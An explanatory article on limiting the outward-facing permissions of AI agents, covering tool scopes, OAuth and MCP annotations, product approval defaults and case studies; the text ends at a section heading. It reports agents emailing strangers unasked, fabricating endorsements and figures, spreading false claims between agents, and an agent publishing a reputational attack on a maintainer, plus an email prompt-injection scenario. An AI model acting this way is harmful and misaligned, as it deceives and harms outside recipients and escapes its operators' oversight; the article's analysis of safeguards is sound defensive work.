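# Limits on what deployed AI agents may send, post and publish

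## What is a public side effect, and what does it mean to limit one?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as "open web page" or "send email". The agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and gives it accounts and instructions. Some tools affect only the operator's computers, but an agent can also use a mail tool to write to strangers, or a browser to fill in a company's contact form, comment on somebody else's code or publish a page. The people it reaches, called its recipients, may never have agreed to deal with it. Limits on what agents may send, post and publish are limits on outward-facing permissions, which are permissions to act on people or services outside the operator's systems.

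### How an agent acts

A language model produces output, and other software has to act on that output before anything changes. *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the sequence. A developer gives the model a list of tools and describes the inputs each one takes. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request containing the tool's name and its arguments, which for an email might be an address, a subject line and a body. The developer's program reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which then outputs another request or a final answer. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the operation instead.

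To act on an outside service, the program usually needs a credential, such as a password, a token or a logged-in session. A mail provider that receives a valid token and a well-formed message will normally deliver the message, whether a person or a model wrote it. The operator can set limits in several places. One is an instruction telling the model not to write to strangers, which the model can disregard. The operator can also program the software to refuse such requests, or obtain a credential that does not permit sending, so that the provider rejects any mail the model tries to send with it.

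### Intended effects and side effects

Suppose two people maintain a small open-source project and set up an assistant to help them. The assistant has access to the project's mailbox and has accounts on its blog and its issue tracker, the public site where users report faults. The maintainers ask it to find out why the latest release crashes on a certain operating system and to explain the cause to the user who reported the crash.

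The intended effect is that this user gets a correct answer. While working on it, the assistant might delete a test file on the maintainers' computer. This is a private side effect because only the maintainers can notice it and only they have to fix it. The assistant might also write to three other users to ask whether they have seen the same crash, or open an issue on another project's tracker because it guesses the fault is there. Either would be a public side effect, since people outside the project would have a message to read and perhaps answer.

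A public side effect is a change outside the operator's own systems that other people can see or must deal with, and that the task did not require or the operator did not intend. A private email to one stranger counts, even though it is not published, because the stranger has to deal with it. If a project's maintainers ask an assistant to answer a bug report, its reply to the reporter does not count, although it goes to an outsider, because sending it was the task. Actions that help the task but that the operator never considered are harder to classify. If a crash can be confirmed only on another user's machine, writing to that user is useful, even necessary, but the maintainers may still object that they never asked the assistant to question people.

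### Ability, permission and authorisation

Whether the maintainers have grounds to object depends on what they authorised. People easily confuse this with what the assistant can do and what its credential allows.

An assistant's abilities depend on its model and tools, while its credential's permissions depend on the service that issued it. What the maintainers meant to authorise depends on their intentions, which their written instructions usually record incompletely. Suppose they wanted only a daily summary of incoming mail. The mail tool they installed can also send, so the assistant can send. The token they approved covers the whole account, including deletion and the rules that forward mail elsewhere. The assistant has no tool for changing those rules, but it may be able to change them if it is given a general-purpose tool that runs arbitrary commands. The maintainers still authorised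 only reading, and a successful login doesn't show otherwise, because it shows only that the credential was valid.

Security engineers treat this mismatch as a flaw in its own right. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, keeps a list of risks for applications built on language models. Its entry *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that lets damaging actions follow from a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever made the model malfunction. The cause may be an ordinary error or prompt injection, in which an agent follows text placed in material it reads as if that text were an instruction. Because the definition leaves the cause open, a developer can reduce excessive agency without first making the model reliable.

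OWASP traces the problem to three roots:

- Excessive functionality means that the agent has functions its job does not need. A developer may, for instance, try out an extension, drop it in favour of a better one and forget to remove it.
- Excessive permissions mean that a tool's credential reaches too far into other systems. OWASP's example is a tool meant to read a database that connects under an identity which can also insert, update and delete records.
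- Excessive autonomy means that a high-impact action goes ahead without anyone confirming it, as when an extension deletes a user's documents without asking.

All three appear in OWASP's scenario of an assistant that summarises a person's incoming mail through a plugin that can also send mail. An attacker emails the victim a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. A plugin that can only read mail would prevent this, as would a read-only token or a rule that the user reviews every draft and presses "send". A cap on the number of outgoing messages would only reduce the damage.

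These remedies suit an assistant that only summarises. The software project's assistant has to answer users, so its maintainers cannot remove the tool that sends messages or the credential that permits sending. They can still apply least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its present task needs, by restricting which messages the assistant may send and to whom.

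Excessive agency rose from sixth place in OWASP's 2025 list to third in the 2026 edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The ranking mostly measures professional concern, because a vote of practitioners made up three-quarters of the weight, according to the security company ReversingLabs. The remaining quarter came from 6,639 incidents that the project had classified from public databases. ReversingLabs also quotes a dissenter, Larry Maccherone of the firm Lumenize, who argues that a system needs agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so limiting that agency makes the system less capable and less secure. His argument is fair for an agent working on its operator's own servers but weaker for mail to strangers, because more agency wouldn't let the assistant undo what a recipient has already read.

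### The six parts of a scope

A permission's scope is its stated limits. A complete scope specifies the action, recipient, content, account, quantity and duration. For the software project, the assistant might be allowed to reply (action) to users who opened an issue this month (recipient), about the fault they reported and without attachments (content), from the project's support address (account), at most ten times a day (quantity), until the next release (duration).

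The permission "The assistant may use email" specifies only the action, and only loosely, since reading, forwarding and deleting are all uses of email. If the maintainers don't specify recipients, the software will accept any address, and if they don't specify a quantity, the assistant can send as many emails as the mail provider allows.

Ordinary login technology has a similar weakness. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a person authorize one program to act on their account with another service. It has a parameter called "scope", though in a narrower sense. In *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell observe that this parameter can express "read access to a profile" but not a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant. Their extension, a proposed internet standard, adds structured fields for the kind of action, where it applies and the kind of data involved.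 A payment request can also include the amount, currency, payee and payee's account. In their worked example, the resulting token expires after 3,600 seconds, which limits how long the permission lasts.

Even a permission with detailed fields can grant more than its author intended. Under Lodderstedt and colleagues' rules, a single entry in a request covers every combination of the values it lists. A program that lists "read" and "write" with "contacts" and "photos" in one entry receives all four combinations. To read only contacts and write only photos, it must submit two separate entries. The same problem can arise in the software project, where the maintainers want the assistant to reply to confidential security reports and publish summaries of ordinary bug reports. If they write one permission that lists "reply" and "publish" beside "security reports" and "bug reports", they also allow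 the assistant to publish the security reports.

Some parts of a scope are much easier to enforce than others. A program can compare an address with a list, count messages, check a date and reject an attachment. Deciding whether a reply is correct, or whether it discloses something a user said in confidence, requires judgement because it can't be specified as a field in a permission.

### Eight actions, sorted

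How tight a scope should be depends on who will notice the action and whether anyone can undo it. An action is irreversible if the agent and its operator cannot fully undo its effects. The table sorts eight actions the project's assistant might take, given ordinary web and mail services.

| Action | Who sees it or must deal with it | Can the project undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a local test file | The maintainers | Yes, if they have a backup |
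| Save a reply in the drafts folder | The maintainers | Yes |
| Email a user who reported a bug | One outsider | No; a second email can only correct the first |
| Comment on a public issue | Anyone, including subscribers who get a copy by mail | In part; the mailed copies remain |
| Publish a blog post | Anyone | In part; feeds and archives may keep copies |
| Edit a page on a public wiki | Anyone, including volunteers who watch the page | The text, yes; the page history usually keeps the edit |
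| Send an outside developer a calendar invitation | One outsider | In part; cancelling may send a second notice |
| Request a web page from a server that publishes its access log | Anyone who reads the log | No; the log belongs to someone else |

How many people can see an action doesn't determine how easily it can be undone. The wiki edit is visible to everyone, yet anyone can restore the old text in moments, while the email goes to one person and can't be recalled. Restoring the wiki text doesn't undo every effect, since people may have read the wrong version in the meantime, and if a volunteer made the repair, the volunteer has lost the time. The calendar invitation becomes a message once it names an outside guest, even though it resembles private bookkeeping, and withdrawing it can mean sending that guest another message.

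The web request is the hardest to classify, but web engineers settled on a convention for it long before agents existed. Under HTTP, the protocol that carries web traffic, a request is "safe" if the requester asks only to read. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, notes that a server may still log a safe request or count it in its statistics. The request remains safe because the requester asked for no change. Under the standard, as quoted in thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, the client "cannot be held accountable" for behaviour it did not request, such as a charge to an advertiser's account when the client follows an advertising link.

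Under this convention the server owner is responsible for the log entry, which seems right when one page is read in the ordinary way. But the convention assumes reasonable use and no unusual burden on the server, and ten thousand requests in an hour are a burden. It also assumes a properly built site. MDN points out that web server software cannot enforce the rule, so a careless developer can create a link that places an order as soon as anything opens it. An assistant that opened every link in the project's mail to see where each one led could place such an order. A requester can also put text of its choosing in a web address, and a public log would then publish that text. Under an older version of the standard, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *9.1.1 Safe Methods*, developers should remember that software represents its user and should make the user aware of actions that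 may have unexpected significance "to themselves or others", but the user may not be present when an agent browses unattended.

### How often agents act irreversibly

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) estimates how common such actions are. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which customers' programs use its models. Claude classified each call using the customer's standing instructions and the conversation so far. It judged 0.8% of the actions irreversible; Anthropic's example is an email to a customer. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval.

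The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, because a transcript can contain a person's words without that person steering anything. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of involvement as upper bounds, though it warns that they may also miss some involvement, since a customer may review actions later, where Anthropic can't see it. Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. The overall figure does not measure how many of the irreversible actions had a person watching.

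The 0.8% needs similar care, because irreversible does not mean public. The category includes destroying the only copy of a private file but probably excludes a public wiki edit. The figure also counts calls rather than jobs. Nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files hundreds of times in one job, and Anthropic acknowledges that its sampling over-represents deployments with many steps. If an agent makes two hundred harmless edits and then emails a stranger, only about 0.5% of its calls are irreversible, even though the job ended with an irreversible action.

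A small share of irreversible actions can also add up to a large number over many calls. The sample contained roughly 8,000 actions that Claude judged irreversible, and every further million calls at the same rate would add another 8,000. Suppose the software project's assistant made 250 calls a day and matched the average. It would take two irreversible actions a day, or about 730 a year. If one in fifty were a mistake, the maintainers would face about fifteen mistakes a year that they could not undo. An assistant that mainly handles correspondence would presumably take irreversible actions at a rate well above the average.

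Ratings of single actions also don't measure how messages accumulate. Claude scored the calls for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Agents that automatically sent meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and only 1.7 for risk. That risk score is reasonable for one reminder. But Anthropic could only analyse API calls individually, without linking them into sessions, so forty reminders from the same agent to one person would appear in the data as forty low-risk events.

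## How do agent products grant or withhold the power to send, post and publish?

To get a message to a stranger, an agent usually needs a tool that can send it, a credential that permits sending, and a network connection to the service that carries it. The product must also allow the action, either automatically or after a person approves it. The product's maker and the operator choose the tools, and the outside service decides which permissions a credential can carry. An administrator or the user can restrict which sites the agent visits. The maker sets the rules for when the agent must ask for approval, and users can often relax them. Blocking any one of these requirements stops the message only if the agent has no other route to the same person, and many agents have several routes.

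### Whether the agent has a tool for it

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through chat services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Its software filters the list of tools before the model receives it. According to OpenClaw, the filter removes any tool excluded by the agent's profile, the operator's list of denied tools, the sandbox or the chat channel's permissions. This is a firmer limit than an instruction not to send, because the model can't use a tool that isn't on its list.

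Administrators make a similar choice for apps connected to ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant. OpenAI has separate controls for who may use an app, which of its actions are enabled, and when ChatGPT asks before taking one. An administrator can therefore let ChatGPT search a mailbox but not send email. OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* explains that for some Outlook actions, a Microsoft administrator must approve the permission before a ChatGPT administrator enables the action. When an app gains new actions, the administrator can have all of them start enabled, only those that read data, or none. Disabling new actions leaves an existing "send" action enabled.

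Installing or removing a tool can express very little of a scope. The maintainers in the earlier example can install or remove "send email", but an ordinary mail tool accepts any address and any text. Removing it also achieves little if the assistant keeps a general-purpose tool. An agent that can run commands can call a mail service with any token it finds on the computer, and an agent that controls a browser can fill in a company's contact form without a token.

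### Labels that a tool's author supplies

Many products take their tools from outside developers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. A "server" offers the tools, and a "client" in the agent product decides when to run them. The server's developer can label each tool with annotations that describe its behaviour. A March 2026 blog post from the MCP project (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes the four annotations that bear on risk. The last column below shows how they apply to a tool that emails strangers.

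| Annotation | Question | Assumed if the author gives no answer | For a mail tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its surroundings unchanged? | No | No |
| destructiveHint | Can its changes destroy something, rather than only add? | Yes | No; a sent email deletes nothing |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | No | No; a repeat sends a second email |
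| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside entities? | Yes | Yes |

The default values are cautious, but destructiveHint is a poor guide to outward-facing actions. The project advises authors to set it to false for operations that only add, so an honest author of a mail tool would do so. A client that warns the user only about destructive tools would then send the mail without a warning. The openWorldHint annotation suits outward-facing actions better, although the project presents it mainly as a reason to distrust the tool's output. Its meaning also varies, since "outside" may mean beyond the company's network or beyond the local machine.

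An annotation is also only the author's description. A server can label a tool read-only and still delete files when the client calls it. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers altogether. The specification calls every annotation a hint and requires clients to distrust it unless they trust the server.

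Annotations are therefore useful mainly inside an organisation that writes its own servers, where a wrong label is more likely to be a mistake than an attack. But most clients trust any server the user has chosen to install, according to the Model Context Protocol post. Many servers have no annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the cautious assumptions. The project recommends network controls or a sandbox to guarantee that a tool can't send data out.

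### What the credential allows

A service can enforce a limit that the tool's author can't override. When a user connects an account through OAuth, the service attaches named permissions called scopes, such as "read mail" or "send mail", to the token. The service defines the available scopes, the developer chooses among them, and the user approves the choice. If no scope matches the permission the developer wants, the developer has to request the nearest broader one.

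Gmail has no permission scope that lets an app write drafts but not send them. Google describes the gmail.compose scope as permission to "manage drafts and send emails", and the broader gmail.modify covers reading, composing and sending. A scope for add-ons, which are small programs that run inside Gmail, also combines drafts with sending, though only while the user interacts with the add-on. The gmail.insert scope lets an app add emails to the user's own mailbox, but Google's description of it doesn't mention drafts.

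So if the maintainers want their assistant to leave draft replies in Gmail, they have to give its software a token that can also send. They can omit the sending function from the software, but the token still permits sending. A read-only token avoids this but is less convenient, because the assistant writes its draft in a chat window and a maintainer has to copy it into an email.

Microsoft separates permission to send messages from permission to read or draft them. Nylas, a company that connects programs to mail services, lists Mail.ReadWrite and Mail.Send as different permissions, and a program with only Mail.ReadWrite can save a draft but can't send it. OpenAI likewise lists Chat.Read and ChatMessage.Send separately among its permissions for Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat service. Neither Mail.Send nor ChatMessage.Send specifies a recipient.

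Slack's chat:write permission lets an app post in conversations it belongs to. Posting in public channels it hasn't joined also requires chat:write.public, which roughly limits the app's audience. GitHub's fine-grained tokens can be limited to selected repositories and can allow writing to issues without allowing changes to code. However, write access to issues includes opening and closing them as well as commenting, so a maintainer can't grant permission only to comment.

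Google also ranks its scopes by sensitivity. Permission to read a mailbox is "restricted", the strictest class, and a developer who stores such data on a server must pass a security assessment. Permission to send is only "sensitive", so a program that can write to anyone but read nothing faces a lighter review. This ranking makes sense for protecting the account holder's data, but it gives little weight to the interests of the people who receive the mail.

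### Why a logged-in browser has no "send" permission to remove

Scopes apply when a program uses a service's programming interface, but an agent that operates a browser uses the website instead. When a person logs in, the site stores a cookie in the browser. The browser attaches that cookie to later requests, so the site treats them as coming from the person. Sites don't normally limit a logged-in session to reading, because people who log in expect to write too. An agent using that session can therefore usually click "Send" as it would any other button.

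Anthropic presents this as a convenience. When Claude Code, its coding agent, is connected to Chrome, it can use Gmail, Google Docs or any other application the user is logged into "without API connectors". This also means limits on a connector don't apply in the browser. If the maintainers gave their assistant a read-only Gmail token but also let it control the Chrome window in which they read their mail, it could send email from that window.

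Some products start the agent in a browser with no logins. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser on a remote computer that doesn't use the cookies, saved passwords or existing sign-ins on the user's device. The user decides which accounts the agent gets by logging in to them through a form that hides the password from the model. The agent can then do most of what the user could on those sites, and each session persists for later tasks until it expires.

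OpenAI also offers a plugin that works in the user's regular Chrome, on sites where the user is already signed in, as OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* explains. Anthropic gives organisations a similar choice between a separate built-in browser and the user's own. OpenClaw uses an isolated browser by default and describes the user's signed-in browser as higher-risk. One way of attaching OpenClaw to the signed-in browser makes Chrome show a prompt that someone at the computer must accept. OpenClaw can also attach through an extension, which it recommends when the user is away and which doesn't require anyone at the computer.

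An agent that can't log in to sites may still be able to send messages through public forms. An earlier version of OpenAI's instructions limited the cloud browser to public sites that required no sign-in or payment, but OpenAI already listed asking businesses for quotes through public forms as one of its uses. In August 2026 the browser gained the ability to sign in, which Notebookcheck reported shortly after OpenAI's documentation had ruled it out. An operator who chose the product because it couldn't log in would have had to notice the change.

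### Which sites the agent can reach

Where an agent has no "send" permission to remove, an operator can still block the whole site. By default, ChatGPT's cloud browser asks the user before it visits a new website. The user can instead let ChatGPT check the address and ask only if it seems unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, an organisation's administrators can list the only sites the browser agent may use or the sites it must avoid.

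Software can easily enforce a list of allowed or blocked sites, but such lists are poor at separating actions on the same site. A maintainer who blocks Gmail to stop the agent from sending mail also stops it from reading mail there. If the maintainer allows an issue tracker so that the agent can look up old bugs, the agent can also post comments there if the browser is logged in.

Google's design for Chrome partly separates permission to read from permission to act. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a gating function that chooses the sites relevant to each task and sorts them into two sets. The agent may only read sites in one set, but may also click and type on sites in the other. The gating function has no access to page content, so text on a page can't directly cause it to add a site. Chrome's first version tracked only the sites where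 the agent could act. Even the full design would leave webmail hard to classify, because reading mail involves clicking on messages and typing searches, and an agent that may click and type may also press "Send".

Chrome also limits what the agent can disclose through the web addresses it opens. Parker describes a fixed check that restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones.

Some website owners also block automated browsers, and OpenAI leaves that decision to them, so a business that doesn't want agents filling in its contact form can try to keep them out. This is the only control described here that belongs to the recipient.

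### What the products ask before acting

The remaining control is to ask the user. The table compares how five products handle outward-facing actions, according to their makers' current documents. For products with several modes, the table shows the default. Google's browser agent is the "auto browse" feature of Gemini in Chrome, described in *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. The OpenClaw entries draw on OpenClaw's *Security* and *Exec approvals*.

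| Product | Whose account | What runs unasked | What needs confirmation | What is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work, cloud browser | The user's, signed in on a remote browser | Ordinary steps on approved sites | New sites; actions that are hard to reverse or create a commitment | Sites the user blocks |
| Claude in Chrome, newer "Cowork" side panel | The user's, in their own Chrome | Actions that pass an automatic safety check | Granting authorisations, changing permission settings, entering sensitive information | Purchases, creating accounts, permanent deletion |
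| Gemini in Chrome, auto browse | The user's, in their own Chrome | Ordinary steps in a task the user has started | Sending communications, submitting forms, scheduling events | Tasks that break Google's use policy |
| Microsoft Agent 365 | The agent's own, or a user's by delegation | What its assigned permissions allow | What the organisation decides | What those permissions leave out |
| OpenClaw | Accounts the user connects | Messages to any connected chat; commands on the user's machine | Attaching to the user's own Chrome, by one of two methods | Commands on a sandbox host |

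Google is the most explicit about messages. 9to5Google (2026) reported that at launch in January 2026, users had to press the "post" button themselves when Gemini prepared something for social media. Google now states that Gemini "aims to" ask for confirmation before it sends communications or submits forms, and it hands control to the user only for steps such as payments, accepting terms of service and creating accounts. The qualifier "aims to" matters because Gemini can ask only if it detects that a click will send something. Chrome identifies banking and medical sites from a fixed list, but no comparable list covers every button on the web that sends a message.

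Chrome adds a separate model, which Parker calls the User Alignment Critic, to check each proposed action before the browser carries it out. The model receives a description of the action but not the raw content of the page, and rejects the action if it doesn't serve the user's goal. This is a sensible defence against hijacking, but it protects strangers less when the user's own goal is the nuisance, such as asking Gemini to send the same pitch to forty companies. Google limits use to 20 tasks a day on one paid plan and 200 on another, but a single task can involve several messages.

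OpenAI's rule for the cloud browser covers actions that are hard to reverse. That appears to include email, although the rule's examples are bookings and payments. For connected apps, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an email, message, comment or invitation among the actions that may need extra review. Users can have ChatGPT always ask, ask only before changes, approve low-risk actions automatically or, for some apps and accounts, allow everything. In workspace agents, which one employee builds and others use, write actions "default to requiring human approval", according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*. The employee who built the agent can change that setting, so the person whose name is on a message may not have chosen whether the agent asks first.

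Under Anthropic's guide, Claude in Chrome may not buy anything in any mode, but sending and publishing are neither forbidden nor listed among the actions that always require permission. In the default mode, Claude can send or publish if its safety check finds no problem. The check looks for signs such as data theft and prompt injection, so it may not catch a polite email to the wrong person. Anthropic advises users to stay close, or to switch to approving each action, when the work includes "messages sent as you". The default is looser for messages than for purchases, even though a mistaken message harms someone else, while a mistaken purchase mostly harms the user, who may be able to return the goods.

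Mistral, a French AI company, sets a stricter default. Its Work agent stops for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system, according to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*. Such a rule requires less judgement about which actions are serious, but the user has to answer more prompts.

OpenClaw restricts outgoing actions the least of the five. An agent with the message tool can write to any conversation on any connected service unless the operator restricts it, and commands run on the user's machine without approval prompts or a list of permitted commands. The defaults, which OpenClaw calls conservative, are much stricter about who can give the agent orders. On most channels, a stranger who writes to the agent gets a pairing code instead of an answer, and the agent takes part only in group chats on an approved list.

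An approval can also cover later actions that the user never reviewed. When OpenClaw runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a user who chooses "Allow Always" for an MCP tool may save a grant that covers that tool with any arguments. The sample configuration in OpenClaw's documentation contains such a grant for a tool called publish_page. A user who meant to approve one page would also have approved every later page, unless the server's settings still required a prompt. OpenClaw ties saved approvals for shell commands to the exact command and the folder in which the user approved it. A similar rule for publishing would tie each approval to a specific page and specific text.

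### An account of its own, or the user's

Most of these products act through the user's own account, so their messages carry the user's name and recipients have no particular reason to suspect that an agent wrote them. The operator can't suspend the account without locking the user out. Google makes the user responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including its mistakes.

Microsoft's platform supports both delegated and autonomous access. With delegated access, as Microsoft describes it, the agent uses a person's rights, and that person controls which ones to hand over. With autonomous access, the agent has its own rights. Microsoft lists sending email and creating meetings from the agent's own mailbox as uses for a separate identity. Some services accept only human users, so Microsoft also provides an "agent's user account" for agents that it says must work as a kind of digital employee.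 Such an agent can obtain a token for chat, mail and files with no person present, according to Microsoft's technical notes.

Giving an agent its own account makes its mistakes easier to trace. Microsoft's security advice describes investigations that stall because the logs show which tool an agent used but not who authorised the action or under what role. It recommends a dedicated identity with a named human owner and a stated purpose, and a shutdown procedure that cancels the agent's tokens. Extra permissions should expire when the work that needed them ends. Several agents shouldn't share one secret, because the operator then can't tell from the logs which agent acted, or cut off one without disrupting the others.

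The drawbacks of giving an agent its own account are mostly administrative. Microsoft says in its notes on Entrabot, a project that connects agents to Teams, that setting up each agent's mail and chat takes 10 to 15 minutes. Each agent also needs its own licence and counts towards the organisation's directory limit, which is 300,000 entries by default. That is tolerable for a permanent assistant but excessive for an agent that exists only for one afternoon's task. An agent with its own account also starts without the user's files and correspondence, so someone has to share what it needs.

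The exchange looks favourable for the two maintainers. They could give their assistant its own support address and issue-tracker account, and keep it out of their personal mail. Users could block the assistant without blocking the maintainers, and could tell which replies came from it if the account's name made that clear. The assistant could still email anyone from the new address unless the maintainers restricted recipients in the mail tool or on the mail server.

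## What happened when agents were given mail and publishing accounts?

Several operators have given agents roughly the same freedom as the maintainers' assistant, which could write to anyone from its own support address. In the three best-documented cases, the agent sent or published through accounts its operator had given it, while working on a goal its operator had set. There is no sign that anyone stole a password or hijacked the agent. All three cases were experiments of a sort, but they ran on live services and reached people who had not agreed to take part.

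### The AI Village emails

The AI Village is an experiment that Sage, a non-profit, has run in public since April 2025. It began with four agents and now has more than fifteen, built on models from competing companies. They share a group chat and work for a few hours each weekday towards a goal that the organisers usually change every week. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, each agent gets a computer on which it can install any application, a GitHub account, and a Google Workspace account, which includes Gmail. In late 2025 the organisers had no rule about whom the agents could write to.

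That autumn they gave the agents the goal of reducing global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool for checking whether someone qualifies for benefits, and the four Claude agents promoted it by email to charities. For another goal, creating a popular daily puzzle game, they wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts. In two weeks they tried to send about 300 emails, and most contained false statements, according to the organisers' own report, AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*

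Some of the false statements spread from one agent to the next. Only one charity, Heifer International, answered the emails about the benefits tool, and both of its replies were rejections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Haiku 4.5 then wrote to other charities that Heifer had adopted it, and Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that Heifer was deploying it globally. Opus 4.1 had received one of the rejections itself. The software included its stored notes in every prompt, and those notes contained both the rejection and Sonnet's version.

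The emails about the game were mostly accurate at first, but after five or ten messages they began to include made-up player numbers and testimonials. An organiser who checked only the first few would generally have missed these false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each sent seven emails. Gemini's were all truthful, according to the organisers, while GPT-5 made up endorsements.

Only a few dozen of the 300 emails reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. Nothing else limited who received the emails, and by Christmas the Village had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, which could find real addresses.

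The goal for Christmas was "Do random acts of kindness." Opus 4.5 chose to thank well-known programmers, among them Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the sequence from the project's public logs. The agent found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which displays the author's email. Over several short sessions, it typed the address, the subject and six paragraphs of praise, clicked "Send" and confirmed that its Sent folder had grown from 58 to 59 messages. It had already emailed Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, who also created programming languages, that morning and was considering Linus Torvalds next. Another agent, GPT-5.2, thanked the staff of the Carpentries, an educational non-profit, and added that they needn't reply.

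The agent took care to confirm that the email had been sent, but the log Willison published contains no sign that it considered whether Pike would want one. Pike responded on the social network Bluesky that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. The email ended with a notice that the project publishes conversations with its agents by default, so even a private complaint might have ended up online. Some of the anger was also directed at Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment, because the email carried the name of its model.

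A cap on quantity would have done little here. If the four Claude agents worked ten weekdays in those two weeks, their 300 attempts average seven or eight per agent per day, below the cap of ten suggested earlier for the software project's assistant. Pike got only one email. The agents needed a limit on whom they could email, and the autumn emails also needed some check on content.

### What the organisers changed

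The organisers published their report on the false emails on 21 November, but they didn't tell the agents to stop sending unsolicited mail until the day after Christmas. In a reply that Willison reproduces, Binksmith conceded that they should probably have done so when the agents began writing to charities. He expected the Christmas emails to have wasted very little time. That is probably right for any single message, but Pike wasn't complaining about lost time.

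Willison at first thought the organisers should have disabled the accounts instead of adding an instruction. He then noticed that an agent with free use of a computer could open a browser and register for webmail elsewhere, so some instruction was necessary anyway. The two measures can work together. A mail server that accepts only approved recipients would block unapproved mail from the account an agent already has, which is the account every agent in these incidents used. The instruction would then be needed only for agents that looked for another route.

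The organisers later replaced the ban with an approval gate. Before contacting a person or posting on a site meant for people, an agent must submit the recipient and the content through a "request outreach approval" tool, and an organiser allows or refuses the message. According to Binksmith, the test is whether the message would provide substantial value to the recipient. The organisers adopted the gate because agents often overestimated that value or didn't consider it. The test is unusual because checks in commercial products mostly concern whether an action is safe and serves the user's goal, and a thank-you note to Pike would have met both criteria.

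The approval tool covers the two parts of the scope that had been missing, but it only works if agents cooperate. The organisers tell agents to use it, and after a refusal the software prompts the agent not to send the message. Gmail will still accept the message if the agent sends it anyway. Agents also need no approval to reply to people who wrote to them first or to contact AI systems outside the Village. The exemption for replies is sensible, since the other person began the exchange, but contact with outside AI systems is riskier because a person may read mail sent to their addresses.

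### An attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library. In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun opened a request to add a small speed improvement to the project. Shambaugh identified the contributor as an AI agent and closed the request. The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, responded with a link to a post on its website, in which it accused him of gatekeeping and wrote, "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." Willison (2026) reported the exchange the next day and called it significantly worse than the Village's emails, because the agent had attacked someone's reputation to get its code accepted.

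Six days after the post appeared, the operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh quotes their explanation at length in a blog post now in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent ran on OpenClaw, which has the loose defaults for outgoing messages described earlier. The operator had given it its own accounts and put it on a sandboxed virtual machine, a simulated computer walled off from the operator's own files. Its job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator also told it to set up a website and blog often about its work. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator did not read the post about Shambaugh before it went up.

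The sandbox kept the agent away from the operator's personal data, as the operator intended, and nothing suggests that any of that data leaked. But this kind of sandbox only limits what an agent can reach on its operator's side. The agent still had an open connection to GitHub and permission to publish there, so the precautions did not protect Shambaugh.

The separate accounts may even have made Shambaugh's position worse, because they lacked the named human owner that Microsoft recommends. He could see which account had attacked him but not whose it was, and had to ask publicly for the operator to contact him. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

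Least privilege would have helped, because the job didn't require a public website. To submit a fix, the agent needed permission to propose code and answer questions about it. The operator wanted the blog to follow the agent's work without getting messages from it, and a private page would have done that equally well. Without the website, the agent could still have posted its accusations as a comment on matplotlib's page, but the project's maintainers could have hidden or deleted it there, whereas Shambaugh had no power over the agent's site.

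The only limit on content was a sentence in the file that described the agent's personality. It prohibited being an "asshole" and leaking private information, and treated everything else as "fair game". The same file contained the lines "Don't stand down" and "Call things out". The agent was also invited to revise the file, so it could loosen the only rule about what it published. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" was added.

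Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a public answer. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that its reporter had used AI to fabricate, and the site later apologised. The agent also published an apology, but it kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about it. The operator said the only correction it received after the negative feedback was "you should act more professional". The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack, and its permission set no limit on how long it could run.

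### How far the agent acted alone

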